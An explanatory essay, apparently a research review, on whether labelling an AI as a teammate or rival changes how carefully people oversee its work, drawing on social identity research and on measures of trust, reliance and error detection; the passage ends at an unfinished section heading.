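# Seeing AI as Teammate or Rival: Effects on Human Oversight

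## Group membership and oversight: the basic ideas

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to control an AI system's output. How well they do it may depend partly on whether they see the system as one of "us" or one of "them". For example, a finance manager might have to decide whether to approve a draft budget report that an AI wrote and that contains mistakes. With the same figures and mistakes in the draft, the manager might hear either that it came from a software tool or that it came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that joined the team six months ago, reports to the manager and has its own box on the department's organisation chart.

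In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this comparison, along with a version about a human employee, on 813 managers. They found that the introduction had no effect on average, but that managers in firms that already list AI agents on their org charts checked the "AI employee" less carefully. It is not obvious why a few words of introduction should matter, since they don't change whether the budget adds up.

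Social psychology offers one possible reason. An ingroup is a group that a person counts as "us", and an outgroup is one they count as "them". People tend to treat the two differently, sometimes on very slight grounds. Since 1996, experimenters have been testing whether people also do this with computers, robots and AI systems.

### The minimal group experiments

In the 1960s, a leading explanation of hostility between groups was that they were competing for the same scarce resources. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif had divided boys at holiday camps into competing sides, and friendships between boys on opposite sides soon broke down. Henri Tajfel, at the University of Bristol, wanted to know how much of this hostility depended on a real conflict. He planned to start with meaningless groups and gradually add meaning until discrimination appeared, but people discriminated even when the groups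 were meaningless.

*Henri Tajfel, experiments*, on the website Age of the Sage, describes the participants in the 1970 study as sixty-four Bristol schoolboys aged fourteen to fifteen, who came in groups of eight and already knew each other from school. The experimenters flashed clusters of dots and asked each boy to guess how many there were. In another version, they showed the boys paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and asked which they liked. They then told each boy privately which group his answers had put him in.

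A boy's answers did not affect which group he was put in. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) describes the assignment as random, while *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) reports that in the dot version every boy was put in the same group. On either account, a boy could learn nothing from his label about the others who shared it.

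Each boy then worked alone through a booklet of payoff tables. In each table, he divided money, in units of a tenth of a penny, between two other boys whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not award money to himself, and his choices were anonymous. Some tables paired two members of his own group, some paired two members of the other group, and some paired one of each.

When both recipients came from the same group, the boys mostly split the money evenly. When the recipients came from different groups, the boys favoured their own. In an example from the online textbook publisher Lumen Learning, a boy could award 13 points each to a member of his own group and an outsider, or 8 to the member and 3 to the outsider. Awarding 13 each was fair, and it gave both his own group and the pair as a whole more points (26 in total against 11). The only reason to choose 8 and 3 was to put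 his own group ahead of the other, and the boys leaned towards that choice even though it gave their group less.

In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) found that the clearest influence on participants' choices was the attempt to make the gap between the groups' payouts as wide as possible. Profit for their own group had some effect, while the size of the total payout had no significant effect. Fairness also influenced their choices.

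An obvious objection is that the boys had some reason for their favouritism, because they believed the people they favoured shared their taste in art. In 1973 Michael Billig and Tajfel openly assigned people to groups at random, and the favouritism persisted. Gerard and Hoyt raised a harder objection in 1974. An experimenter who hands out group labels and then a booklet full of them strongly suggests that groups should matter, and perhaps the participants were just doing what seemed to be wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that few participants had any idea of the hypothesis when questioned afterwards, and that those few did not always act in line with it. They added that even if the suggestion was enough, someone would still have to explain why it so easily produces competition and not, say, a joint effort to get as much money as possible out of the experimenters. This second reply allows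 that the result may reflect what people have learned to expect of groups. But for oversight, it hardly matters whether a reviewer favours "us" out of deep motive or habit.

*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, calls the finding relatively reliable. It describes a 2025 study that found favouritism in all twenty countries it covered, though the strength varied considerably. It also summarises a 2017 meta-analysis that found stronger discrimination when participants thought they had chosen their group or shared a fate with its members, and weaker discrimination when the experimenters stressed equality. Most of the older samples were white, middle-class students in rich countries.

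The minimal group experiments show that a trivial label can shift how people share out rewards among other people. They did not test whether a label shifts how hard people look for errors in a machine's work. The boys had no work to check and faced no consequences for underpaying a stranger, whereas the finance manager who signs off a bad budget may have to explain it to someone.

### Social identity theory and self-categorization theory

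Tajfel and Turner developed social identity theory to explain these results. They define social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the groups the person belongs to. People want to think well of themselves, so they want to think well of their groups, and a group can only look good by comparison with another group. People therefore have a motive to see their own group come out ahead, and in Tajfel's booklets it could do so only by getting more money.

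The theory predicts favouritism only when three conditions are met. The person has to identify with their group, not just be assigned to it by somebody else. The situation has to offer something to compare the groups on. And the other group has to be worth comparing with, which depends on how similar and close at hand it is, and how prominent at that moment. A radiologist might well feel measured against a program that reads scans, but is unlikely to feel that way about one that books meeting rooms.

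People do not always favour their own group. Groups that lose a contest they regard as fair sometimes accept that the winners are better, and members of low-status groups may rate the other group above their own. Chess players who let an engine settle an argument about a position likewise defer to it without thinking of it as one of themselves. Favouritism can also reverse within a group, as in the black sheep effect, where people judge a member who lets the group down more harshly than an outsider who behaves the same way.

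Turner and colleagues later developed self-categorization theory, set out in a 1987 book, which is about how people decide which group is relevant. Hornsey's review distinguishes three levels at which people can define themselves: as a human being, as a member of a particular group, and as a distinct individual. As one level becomes more prominent in a person's mind, the others fade.

Which category a person uses depends on accessibility and fit. A category is accessible if something in the situation has just brought it to mind or if the person uses it all the time. It fits if the differences between the categories seem large compared with the differences within them, and if people behave in line with the stereotypes of their categories. Suppose three analysts and an AI system are preparing a bid against another firm. How the analysts categorize the AI can change even if the system doesn't.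 If they are thinking about the competitor, "our team" fits the situation and may include the AI. If they are thinking about how the AI produced forty pages overnight while they slept, "people and machines" fits better, and the AI is no longer in their group.

When a category is prominent, people start to see its members as more or less interchangeable, which Turner and colleagues call depersonalization. A reviewer might then judge an AI by a general idea of machines, or of teammates, and pay less attention to that system's record.

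Tajfel and Turner describe a group as people who see themselves as members of the same category and share some emotional involvement in it. An AI may well not meet that description. But they define intergroup behaviour by how the person acting classifies self and other, so a manager can treat ALEX-3 as one of the team, and act differently as a result, whether or not ALEX-3 has a self-image.

### Oversight, trust and reliance

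"Oversight" covers several kinds of behaviour, and a change in one need not bring the same change in another. With the budget report they look like this:

| Behaviour | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watches the system at work for signs of trouble | The manager scans the AI's activity log and notices that it has stopped reading one division's accounts |
| Verifying | Checks a particular output against something else | The manager adds up the travel invoices and compares the sum with the draft |
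| Accepting | Lets the output stand | The manager signs the report |
| Overriding | Rejects or replaces the output | The manager deletes the AI's sales forecast and enters a different one |
| Escalating | Asks someone else to review the work | The manager sends a doubtful page to the financial controller |
| Stopping | Halts the system | The manager suspends the AI's access to the ledger after it enters a payment twice |

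European law has a similar list. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the human oversight clause of the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system safely. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has left the human oversight duties for standalone high-risk systems unchanged but postponed the compliance date to 2 December 2027.

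Escalation is not among the abilities the clause lists, and it is the hardest of the six to judge. A count of escalations doesn't distinguish a manager who properly passes on a page after reaching the limit of what they know from one who avoids the job by passing on the whole report unread.

Trust is also different from reliance. Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is acting on its output. They often go together, but a manager who reports distrusting AI may still sign its drafts without checking them because there are thirty to get through. Another manager may trust the system completely but recheck every figure because company policy requires it. The second manager would score higher on a trust questionnaire, even though the first relies on the system more. A finding that people trust an AI teammate more therefore doesn't show what they do when the teammate is wrong.

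People can over-rely on AI by accepting wrong output, or under-rely on it by rejecting correct output. The AI Act mentions only over-reliance, which it calls automation bias, and calls for overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Giving software a colleague's name and job title is a decision about design and context, so if such labels affect how reviewers check output, making reviewers aware of automation bias would leave one of its causes in place.

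How often people follow an AI is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they oversee it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an image-recognition task in which workers gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. On some images, most people were right and the AI was wrong. On others, the AI was right and people hardly ever were, so following it amounted to blind delegation. On a third group, people were often right on their own and did even better after reconsidering their answer with the AI's suggestion. A worker who accepts every recommendation therefore gains on some images and loses on others. If a friendly introduction made reviewers accept ten per cent more of an AI's output, that would be an improvement for those who had been rejecting good work but a danger for those who had been accepting bad work, and the acceptance rate alone would not distinguish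 the two cases.

### Four meanings of "ingroup AI"

Researchers have used the language of ingroups and teammates for at least four different arrangements.

An AI can be on a person's team in the sense that the two work on the same task and win or lose together, whatever anyone calls the AI. This arrangement most closely resembles the minimal group experiments, but it adds a common fate, which research on human groups suggests should strengthen favouritism.

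An AI can also be labelled a colleague without any change in the task or the stakes. ALEX-3 is a slightly imperfect example, because the conditions differed in more than the label. Managers who read about ALEX-3 learned that it had been on the team for six months, while those in the software condition had only recently started using their tool and had produced the draft with it themselves. The label therefore came with a history, a rank and a suggestion about whose work the draft was. That suggestion could matter more than any fellow feeling. For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about their use of large language models. When participants described a model as a tool, they spoke of reviewing its output and owning the decision. When they described it as a teammate, many were unsure who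 would answer for a mistake, although they valued the arrangement for brainstorming. These are accounts of practice rather than measurements, but they suggest that seeing an AI as a teammate could change oversight by blurring responsibility, even without ingroup favouritism.

An AI can also share a group with a person outside the task, such as a nation or political side. These groups have histories, and people may care about them much more than about a shared preference for Klee. Shared membership also helps people predict the AI's answers. A conservative who learns that an AI leans conservative may accept its advice because the two already agree. Billig and Tajfel ruled out this explanation for human groups by assigning people at random, but an experiment on a "compatriot" AI has to rule it out another way.

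Lastly, people can categorize AIs as one group and humans as another. This is the most inclusive level in self-categorization theory, and at this level every AI is an outgroup member by default. An AI counts as ingroup only for someone whose idea of "us" is broad enough to include machines. "Human" is probably a weak identity most of the time, because everyone else in the room is human too. The presence of a capable machine strengthens that identity by providing a contrast, particularly if people think the machine threatens their jobs.

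These four need not have the same effects, and a system can belong to the group in some of these senses but not others. ALEX-3 could share the manager's targets, have a colleague's title and come from a company in the manager's own country, and the manager could still regard it as one of the machines. If self-categorization theory is right that the levels compete, what the manager does with ALEX-3's draft will depend on which of these descriptions is most salient to the manager at the time. An experiment on shared nationality therefore cannot establish what happens when a firm puts software on its organisation chart, and a survey about machines taking jobs is weak evidence about how people treat a machine they work with every day.

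## What theory predicts about checking a teammate or a rival

Social identity theory predicts that people favour their own group, but not how carefully they will check a group member's work. A manager who thinks well of ALEX-3 might skim its drafts, expecting them to be right, or read them twice because a bad one would embarrass the team. Psychologists have described several mechanisms that could apply. Some predict opposite results, and more than one could affect the same reviewer.

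### A simple model of checking

Suppose a reviewer checks a piece of work only when the expected cost of letting it through is greater than the cost of checking it:

p × s × L > c

Here p is the error rate the reviewer expects, s is the share of the blame the reviewer would feel for a missed error, L is the loss an error would cause, and c is the time and effort the check takes. The numbers below are only illustrative.

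A manager expects 5% of draft budgets to contain a serious error. An error would cost $1,000, and the manager would feel all of the blame, so s is 1. The left side is $50, which is more than the $30 worth of time a check takes, so the manager checks.

Suppose the manager learns that an "AI employee" wrote the draft. The manager might expect fewer errors from a colleague, say 2%, which lowers the left side to $20. Or the manager might still expect 5% but feel only half the blame, because the colleague seems to carry the rest, which lowers the left side to $25. In both cases, the manager skips the check.

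Both lapses lead the manager to sign the draft without reading it, but they need different remedies. The manager who expects 2% needs evidence of the real error rate, such as a record of past mistakes. A reminder about responsibility wouldn't help, since this manager already feels fully responsible. The manager who feels half the blame already has the right error rate in mind, and needs to know who will have to answer for the report. If a manager has both lapses, the left side is only $10. Correcting one raises it to $20 or $25, which is still too low, so a firm that tried one remedy at a time would see no improvement from either. Cheaper checks would help a manager with only one of the lapses, who would go back to checking if a check cost $15.

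A manager who bears full blame for errors stops checking only when p falls to 3% or below. A label that lowers the expected error rate from 20% to 10% would therefore change the manager's questionnaire answers but not whether they check.

The model assumes that a check finds every error. In the first example, a check that finds half of them would be worth $25. The model also treats checking as all or nothing, but in practice people can read a report more or less closely.

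### Expecting fewer errors from teammates

In this model, leniency means a low p. People tend to assume that members of their own group make sensible decisions, so they see less reason to look for mistakes.

Some of the best behavioural evidence comes from experimental stock markets. Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014), in *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, randomly assigned participants in Southeast Asia and North America to markets that were either ethnically uniform or included at least one member of an ethnic minority. Participants had all the information they needed to work out the stocks' value, and kept their earnings in cash. They could see who else was in their market before trading began, but traded through computers without knowing who made each offer.

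Prices in the mixed markets matched true values 58% better. Traders in the uniform markets were more likely to accept offers, especially offers far from the true value. The two sets of traders had done equally well on a pricing test beforehand, so those in the uniform markets were no less skilled. Levine and colleagues conclude that people in uniform markets trusted each other's decisions too much and examined them less.

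This is fairly close to oversight, because participants could calculate the right answer and stood to lose money by ignoring it. But a trader may knowingly buy an overpriced stock hoping to resell it for more, which isn't the same as failing to check. There was also no market in which traders knew nothing about each other, so it is hard to say whether similarity made people careless or difference made them careful. And since the offers were anonymous, traders were responding to the make-up of the whole market, so the result doesn't show that they would have been lenient towards a particular member of their group.

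### Sharing the work and the blame

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when sharing it than when doing it alone. In 1979 the psychologists Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked students to shout and clap as loudly as they could. The students made less noise when they believed others were shouting with them.

A reviewer might loaf in a similar way when an AI is supposed to check its own figures. If the reviewer thinks the AI will catch half of its errors, the expected error rate in the finished draft falls from 5% to 2.5%, and a check that costs $30 is worth only $25. Sometimes the reviewer will be right, and skipping the check will be reasonable.

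People may not loaf more with a teammate than with a tool. Karau and Williams found in a 1993 meta-analysis that people loaf more when they expect their co-workers to perform well, but less when they value the group. A very capable AI on a team the reviewer cares about would therefore both encourage and discourage loafing. Researchers have since measured loafing in people working alongside robots.

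Transfer of responsibility lowers s instead. People rarely blame a spreadsheet for a bad budget, but a "colleague" with a name and a manager looks like someone who could share the blame. Yet the firm can't meaningfully discipline ALEX-3. If the manager feels half responsible and nobody can hold the AI to account for the other half, there is a gap between felt and enforceable responsibility, called the accountability wedge.

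Making the reviewer accountable, the natural remedy, doesn't always improve judgement. In a 1999 review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock defined accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. They found that it encourages careful, self-critical thought only under fairly specific conditions. People need to know before they make up their minds that they will have to explain their thinking, and they should not know what the audience wants to hear. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how the person reached the decision.

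People tend to drift towards their audience's view when they know what it is, but if they learn about the audience only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have already done. So a manager who knows that the chief executive is proud of the firm's AI employees may feel very accountable and still approve their drafts. A manager who has to explain an approval a month later may spend that month finding reasons it was correct. Raising s in the model would help only if the person the manager answers to wants errors found.

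### Harsher judgement after a failure

The black sheep effect seems to contradict leniency. In the original experiments, published in 1988, José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens asked Belgian students to judge likeable and unlikeable people who were either Belgian or North African. The students rated likeable Belgians above likeable North Africans, but unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans. The usual explanation is that a bad member threatens the group's image, and people protect that image by treating the member as not really one of them.

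The effect may depend on how close-knit the group is. Lewis and Sherman (2010), in *Perceived Entitativity and the Black-Sheep Effect*, gave 53 American students from fraternities and sororities either two good essays or two essays full of spelling mistakes and muddled paragraphs. For some students, one essay was supposedly by a member of their own fraternity or sorority and the other by a member of a different one. For the rest, one was supposedly by someone in their own section of a large psychology course and the other by someone in a different section.

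On a nine-point scale, the students rated a good essay 6.07 when the writer belonged to their own fraternity or sorority and 4.79 when the writer was an outsider. They rated a bad essay 1.38 when it came from a fellow member and 1.92 when it came from an outsider. The course sections made no reliable difference. But the sample was small, and the overall pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

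If Lewis and Sherman are right, a failing AI on a small project team should draw more anger than one that comes from the reviewer's country, because people see work teams as more unified than nationalities. *Black sheep and expectancy violation* (Biernat, Vescio and Billings, 1999) used a setting closer to a working team. White participants played a game with a live Black or White partner who helped the team succeed or fail. They judged White partners more extremely than Black partners, but the difference was reliable only when the partner played badly.

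The type of failure also matters. *Explaining Extremity in Evaluation of Group Members* (Bettencourt, Manning and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 201 studies and found that when someone did something bad that broke the group's norms, people judged a member of their own group more harshly than an outsider by 0.61 standard deviations, a fairly large difference. Tang, Shepherd and Kay (2023) found a stronger effect for moral offences than for weak or non-moral ones. A wrong total in a budget might therefore do little more than irritate people, while an invented invoice could lead them to judge a teammate more harshly than an outsider.

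However, the effect may be much weaker than those results suggest. Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, point out that many of the earlier experiments had very small samples, some of only a few dozen people. Their own six studies in France and the United States, with 1,132 participants in total, found essentially no difference (−0.01 standard deviations). But their groups were broad categories such as Americans, French people and the young, where Lewis and Sherman would expect little effect anyway. These results are strong evidence against a general black sheep effect but weaker evidence against one in close-knit teams. Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter (2026), in *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19*, also found no evidence that social identity affected how harshly people judged rule-breakers.

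Most of these experiments measured opinions. Rullo, Presaghi and Livi (2015), in *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants*, had 52 students play a competitive game in which one player was unfairly aggressive. The students rated an aggressive member of their own group more harshly than an aggressive outsider, but they did not retaliate more. A reviewer could similarly rate an AI teammate harshly after it fails and keep accepting its work.

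There is some evidence that people who identify strongly with a group pay more attention to its bad members. In *Protecting the Ingroup*, Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2001) asked psychology students to read descriptions of three good psychologists and one bad one while listening to a tape about Andorra. The researchers then used a quiz about the tape to estimate how much attention the students had given to each psychologist. Compared with students who identified weakly with psychologists, those who identified strongly gave more attention to the bad one relative to the good ones. The researchers suggest that these students were looking for grounds to exclude the bad psychologist from the group.

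Leniency and the black sheep effect can therefore both occur in the same reviewer at different times. Leniency makes the reviewer less likely to notice the first error, and the black sheep effect can begin only after they have noticed one. The effect may then last, because *Exemplary Self-Discipline, Leniency towards Others* reports that after a breach, people rebuild trust less readily with members of their own group than with outsiders. Being lenient until an error is noticed would be bad for oversight if the first error were serious.

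### Checking or rejecting outsiders

If people assume that outsiders are less reliable, p goes up and they check more. Besides reporting on their own markets, Levine and colleagues cite research in which students who expected to join an ethnically diverse discussion group read the materials more thoroughly. They also cite a study in which diverse juries deliberated longer and made fewer inaccurate statements. An organisation would want this vigilance if the extra checks were worth the time.

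But people can be more vigilant towards a rival without judging it more harshly. Bettencourt and colleagues tested the theory that people judge outsiders more extremely because they know less about them. They found no reliable tendency for people to rate an outsider's bad work lower than the same work by a member of their own group. If people catch more errors by a rival AI, it will probably be because they look harder, not because they treat the same error as more serious.

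A reviewer can also reject the work without reading it. This stops every error, but if an AI is wrong in 5 out of 100 drafts, the reviewer throws away 95 good ones. The checking model suggests that this rarely makes sense. Suppose rewriting a draft from scratch costs $200 and a check costs $30. A reviewer who expects half the drafts to be wrong would pay an average of $130 per draft to check them all and rewrite the bad ones. Rejecting every draft becomes cheaper only if the reviewer expects more than 85% of them to be wrong. People who reject all AI work therefore probably have another reason, such as not wanting a machine to do the job.

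Outgroup homogeneity is the tendency to see members of another group as more alike than members of one's own. In 1982 Bernadette Park and Myron Rothbart asked 90 sorority members to judge how similar the women were in their own sorority and in two others. All of them judged their own sorority to be more varied. According to self-categorization theory, this happens because people usually think about another group by contrasting it with their own, and pay little attention to differences within it.

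People can then draw different conclusions from the same bad act. Khosrowtaj and colleagues (2024) studied two ways Germans might protect their group's image: treating a German offender as an exception, and blaming a Muslim offender's culture for the offence. A reviewer who sees AI as an outgroup might likewise trust an unrelated scheduling assistant less after an invoice-reading program makes a mistake. In the model, one AI system's failure then raises p for all AI systems.

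Generalising from one AI system to another is sometimes reasonable. Two products with different names may run on the same underlying model, so a fault in one can be good evidence about the other. It would be biased to generalise just as readily between systems with nothing relevant in common.

### When the quality of the work matters more

All of these mechanisms might be unimportant if a reviewer can see how good the work is. Bettencourt and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard, which found that information about an individual generally affects judgments more than the individual's group does. In the essay experiment, the quality of the writing had an effect size of .723 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .070 for the pattern that involved group membership.

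But Lewis and Sherman had made the bad essays unmistakably bad, and oversight is difficult mainly when errors aren't obvious. A reviewer who never adds up the invoices has no direct information about whether the total is right. The traders in the stock market experiment could have calculated the true values, yet the composition of the market still affected what they paid. Performance can outweigh group membership only if people look at it, so group effects should be largest when the system is new or its errors are subtle, and should fade as reviewers see how often the system is wrong.

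### Applying human rules to machines

So far the evidence concerns how people judge other people. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University argued that people apply the same social rules to machines, a claim known as "computers are social actors". They usually tested it by repeating an experiment behind an established finding about human behaviour, with a computer in place of one of the people.

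Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) cite politeness as an example. People rated a computer more kindly when the computer itself asked for the rating than when they gave the rating elsewhere. Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed further experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers and reciprocated towards them. In one experiment, people judged the content on a "specialist" television set to be better than the content on a "generalist" set. This resembles calling a program an "AI employee", since the television's label affected how people judged its content.

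Nass and Moon describe these responses as mindless, meaning that a social cue sets off a habit before the person has considered whether it makes sense. They reject the idea that people really think of computers as human. If they are right, a job title could make a manager more lenient towards ALEX-3 even though the manager would say it is only software. A questionnaire about whether the AI is a teammate could miss the effect.

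People who respond socially to a computer may still respond less strongly than they would to a person. *Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) tested this by asking 130 students to discuss by text which items would be most useful after a plane crash in the desert. Every student received replies from the same script, but half believed the replies came from a computer program and half believed they came from another student in the next room.

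Students who thought they were talking to a person wrote longer comments than those who thought they were talking to a program. They also made over four times as many statements that were hostile or about the relationship, such as compliments, personal disclosures and questions about what the partner thought (11.9 on average, against 2.8). The script was the same in both conditions, so more fluent AI replies might not be enough to remove this difference. Yet the students considered the supposed program and the supposed person equally expert, so beliefs about competence may carry over to machines more fully than politeness or loyalty. In the checking model, that would make changes in p easier to produce than effects that depend on caring about the other party.

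Perceiving a mind in an AI could affect how people assign responsibility more than how accurate they expect it to be. In a 2007 survey, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people judge minds on two dimensions: experience, such as the capacity to feel pain, and agency, such as the capacity to plan and act. Respondents credited a robot with some agency but very little experience. The more agency they saw in a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for doing wrong. A reviewer who sees agency in an AI may therefore find it easier to give it part of the blame, which lowers s. People can expect accuracy without perceiving agency, as they do with pocket calculators. If blame shifts because of perceived agency, an "AI employee" label should reduce responsibility mainly among people who think the system can make its own decisions.

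Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, considered the possibility that people who behave socially towards a computer are instead responding to an unseen programmer. If so, the relevant group would be the people who built the AI. A reviewer might trust a system because it came from a company in the reviewer's own country, without thinking of the system itself as "one of us".

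### Predictions compared

Experimenters have since tested the black sheep effect directly with machines, as in *The black sheep effect: The case of the deviant ingroup robot*. The table lists what each mechanism predicts for an AI and what kind of result would help distinguish that mechanism from the others.

| Mechanism | How the reviewer sees the AI | Prediction for error catching | Result that would support it |
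|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Teammate | Catches fewer errors because they seem unlikely | Checking recovers when the reviewer learns the true error rate |
| Social loafing | Teammate, especially a capable one | Puts less effort into checking shared work | Effort recovers when others can see the reviewer's own contribution |
| Transfer of responsibility | Colleague who can take blame | Catches fewer errors while still expecting them | Checking recovers when the reviewer alone must answer for the result |
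| Black sheep effect | Teammate in a close-knit group | Judges a known failure more harshly, and may check more closely afterwards | Ratings fall further after a teammate's error than after an outsider's identical error |
| Vigilance | Rival or outsider | Catches more errors | The reviewer spends longer checking and still accepts correct work |
| Blanket rejection | Rival or outsider | Stops errors but also discards correct work | Rejections rise for right and wrong output alike |
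| Outgroup homogeneity | One of "the machines" | Checks or rejects other systems more after one fails | Distrust spreads even to systems that share no relevant technology |
| Performance outweighs group | Either | Catches the same number of errors whatever the label | Any early difference fades as the reviewer sees more of the system's work |

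## How oversight is measured

Researchers have to quantify "checking less carefully" before they can test any of these predictions, and their choice of measure can determine the result. They might ask participants how much they trust an AI teammate, or plant mistakes in the teammate's work and count how many participants find. These two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same label.

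### Trust questionnaires and trust games

The easiest method is to ask people to rate statements such as "the system is reliable" and average their answers. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a 12-item trust scale that researchers have validated for current AI applications, and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when the researchers changed how trustworthy the system was. The short form also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system, though people don't always do what they intend.

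Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found that two scales for trust in automation measured different things (*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*). A single scale can also mix several kinds of trust. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-item scale meant to cover benevolence, integrity and competence. Answers about benevolence and integrity were almost perfectly correlated (.966), so the researchers combined them into "human-like trust" and kept competence separate.

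Group labels could make an AI seem better-intentioned without making it seem more accurate. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted whether people followed it. A label that increased only human-like trust would therefore raise the average trust score but might not change behaviour.

Trust games measure trust by having people risk money. In the standard version, one player receives $10 and chooses how much to send to a partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. Trust is scored as the share sent, so a player who sends $6 scores 0.6. But the game tests whether the player expects fair treatment, while someone reviewing a budget needs to know whether the totals are right. Players may also send money because they are generous or enjoy risk. If the partner is a program, players have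 to guess who keeps its winnings.

### Following the AI's advice

Measures of reliance come closer to oversight. Most experiments let people revise their answer after seeing the AI's, as *Barriers to AI Adoption* did. The simplest score is the switch fraction:

switch fraction = times the person changed to the AI's answer ÷ times they first disagreed with it

Suppose a radiologist disagrees with an AI on 20 scans and switches on 12 of them, for a score of 0.6. That could be good or bad, depending on which 12. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe two scores that take this into account:

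relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's correct answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

If the AI was right on 10 of the disputed scans and the radiologist was right on the other 10, the 12 switches might be 9 good and 3 bad, which would make the two scores 0.9 and 0.7. With 6 good and 6 bad switches, the scores would be 0.6 and 0.4, but the switch fraction would be the same.

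Neither score counts cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, and an AI's agreement can strongly influence people's decisions. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which each team of experienced players had two AI teammates. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

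Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this, so participants had already worked on the problem before they saw the AI's answer. A manager who receives a finished draft from ALEX-3 hasn't written a budget of their own to compare it with. Participants in the usual experiment therefore have little chance to make the lapse that matters most in practice, which is not working on the problem at all. Gor and colleagues partly avoided this by also having teams decide, before seeing the AI's answer, whether to let it answer some questions on its own.

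For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 130 has moved 30 of the 40 points toward the advice, which gives a weight of advice of 0.75. A score of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Whether 0.75 was wise depends on the right answer. The advice cut the person's error from 35 to 5 if the right answer was 135, but raised it from 0 to 30 if the right answer was 100.

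People with very different habits can have the same average weight on advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) notes that studies typically report a mean weight of about 0.3. A person who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice gets that score, as does one who ignores the advice seven times out of ten and copies it the other three. The second person is more like a manager who signs some reports unread. The formula is also unreliable when the first answer is close to the advice. For example, someone who goes from 139 to 142 after advice of 140 scores 3.

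### How well trust scores predict reliance

People who trust automation more don't necessarily depend on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was "quite low" on average. They also found that when experiments made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, since someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

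The mismatch can also go the other way. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave people a colour-identification aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but trust didn't differ between the groups. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students showed low trust in AI but high reliance on it, and the reverse for human experts. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) preferred the AI's advice, but neither AI nor human advice changed their behaviour when an incentive was attached.

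Whether trust predicts reliance may depend partly on when trust is measured. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found that a person's general tendency to trust doesn't predict reliance. In its experiment, participants instead rated their trust after each problem, and the paper compared each rating with what the participant did on the next problem.

Trust scores carry some information. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how much they followed an AI's advice. Those with more trust were more likely to adopt correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. Their trust seems to have been a general readiness to accept the AI's recommendations.

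### Errors caught

A more direct test is to plant errors and see which ones people flag. Three scores are common:

recall = errors caught ÷ errors present

precision = errors caught ÷ items flagged

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose Reviewer A checks 100 items, 20 of which are wrong, and catches 14 of the errors but also flags 8 of the 80 correct items. Recall is 14 ÷ 20, or 0.70; precision is 14 ÷ 22, or 0.64; and F1 is 0.67. A reviewer who flagged everything would score perfectly on recall alone, but would have a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33. Wiles and colleagues used F1 as their main measure of how well managers reviewed documents.

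F1 depends on how common errors are, so comparing it across studies is risky. If A worked just as well on 200 items with only 10 errors, A would catch 7 and wrongly flag 19, and F1 would drop to 0.39. Precision is also only accurate if the researcher knows about every error. If a manager flags a real problem that nobody planted, it is counted as a false alarm.

### Telling leniency from inattention

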